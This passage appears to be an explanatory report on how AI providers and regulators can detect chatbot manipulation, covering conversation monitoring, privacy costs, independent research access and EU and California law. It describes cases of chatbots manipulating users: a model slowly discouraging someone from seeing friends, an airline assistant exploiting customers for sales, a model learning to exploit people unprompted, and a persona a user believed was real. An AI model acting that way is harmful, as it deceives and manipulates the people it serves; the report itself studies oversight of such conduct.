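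Group summaries may not be anonymous either. Before publishing summaries in August 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them, and the researchers couldn't identify anyone. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries from a local copy of Clio could leak the medical history in up to 65 percent of invented medical chats. They dispute that the audit rules out such leaks.

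The privacy objection is strongest against searching everyone's chats all the time, especially with a detector 94 percent of whose alarms are false. It is weaker against searching a random sample, although the people sampled still lose some privacy without having done anything suspicious. A provider could ask for volunteers instead, but people who trust a manipulative chatbot might volunteer more or less often than others, which would distort the results.

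Matched tests and refusals barely affect users' privacy, so a provider should use them first. It can then justify sampling real chats to look for problems the tests miss. Reading a particular person's history needs a stronger reason, such as a tip from another company that the account is being used for fraud.

### What providers may not see

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could have missed a chatbot that slowly discouraged someone from seeing friends over 20 short chats, each of which might look harmless. To detect this, the provider would have to keep and link a person's chats for months, which would make the privacy problem much worse.

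Unlike an encrypted messaging service, an AI model has to process readable text to reply. Some services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, do this on specially protected computers designed so that even the company operating them can't read the chat. The model can still refuse a request, and monitoring software on the user's device can still read the screen, but the provider can't sample conversations later.

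**Models on private computers.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider, as researchers did in the German university phishing experiment. A scam center that does the same leaves no chats for an AI company to investigate, so defenders must rely on other evidence, such as phone numbers and bank accounts.

Businesses such as airlines often connect their websites to another company's model. Anthropic excluded business customers from its published Clio research. It includes some of their traffic in safety investigations, but not traffic from certain trusted organizations whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data. An airline can read its assistant's chats, but it may itself have set the assistant's sales goal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register such goals, so investigators could look them up instead of guessing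 from the replies.

A provider has a conflict of interest if it profits from the persuasion it is supposed to detect. If users give higher ratings to chats that distort their beliefs, preventing the distortion could make the product less popular. A provider that sells sponsored recommendations has an even more direct reason not to look for such persuasion.

Outside researchers could reduce this last problem. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies using Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers could publish unflattering results, and the company could review their work only for matters such as privacy and accuracy.

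None of the three studies was designed to look for manipulation. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, and they saw only summaries and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying chats. It removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. A regulator investigating a reluctant provider would probably need the power to choose its own questions and inspect some original conversations.

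### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behavior, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. The ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Since August 2, 2025, companies that break the ban have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

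The ban applies whether distorting someone's behavior is the system's objective or only its effect. This could cover a model that learned to exploit people without being told to, although it is less clear when such a model's techniques count as purposefully manipulative. The airline's assistant might be exploiting a customer's economic circumstances, but a regulator could decide that losing $270 on one ticket isn't significant harm. Ordinary consumer law might be more useful here, since it already prohibits businesses from misleading their customers.

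Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't tell providers to search private conversations for manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer because it lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess before release and monitor afterward. The code focuses mainly on manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so it applies more clearly to a chatbot that misleads millions of people one at a time than to a single fraudulent call to a clerk.

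The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta declined. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2, 2025, whether or not a company signed the code, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs but not those used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the airline's assistant. Operators must clearly disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

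The law might have helped someone in California in the position of Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed that Meta's "Big sis Billie" was real. But a court would have to decide whether a notice that soon scrolls off the screen is clear enough. The law requires reminders at least every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, so a confused 76-year-old might not get them.

People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report how often their chatbots manipulated anyone.
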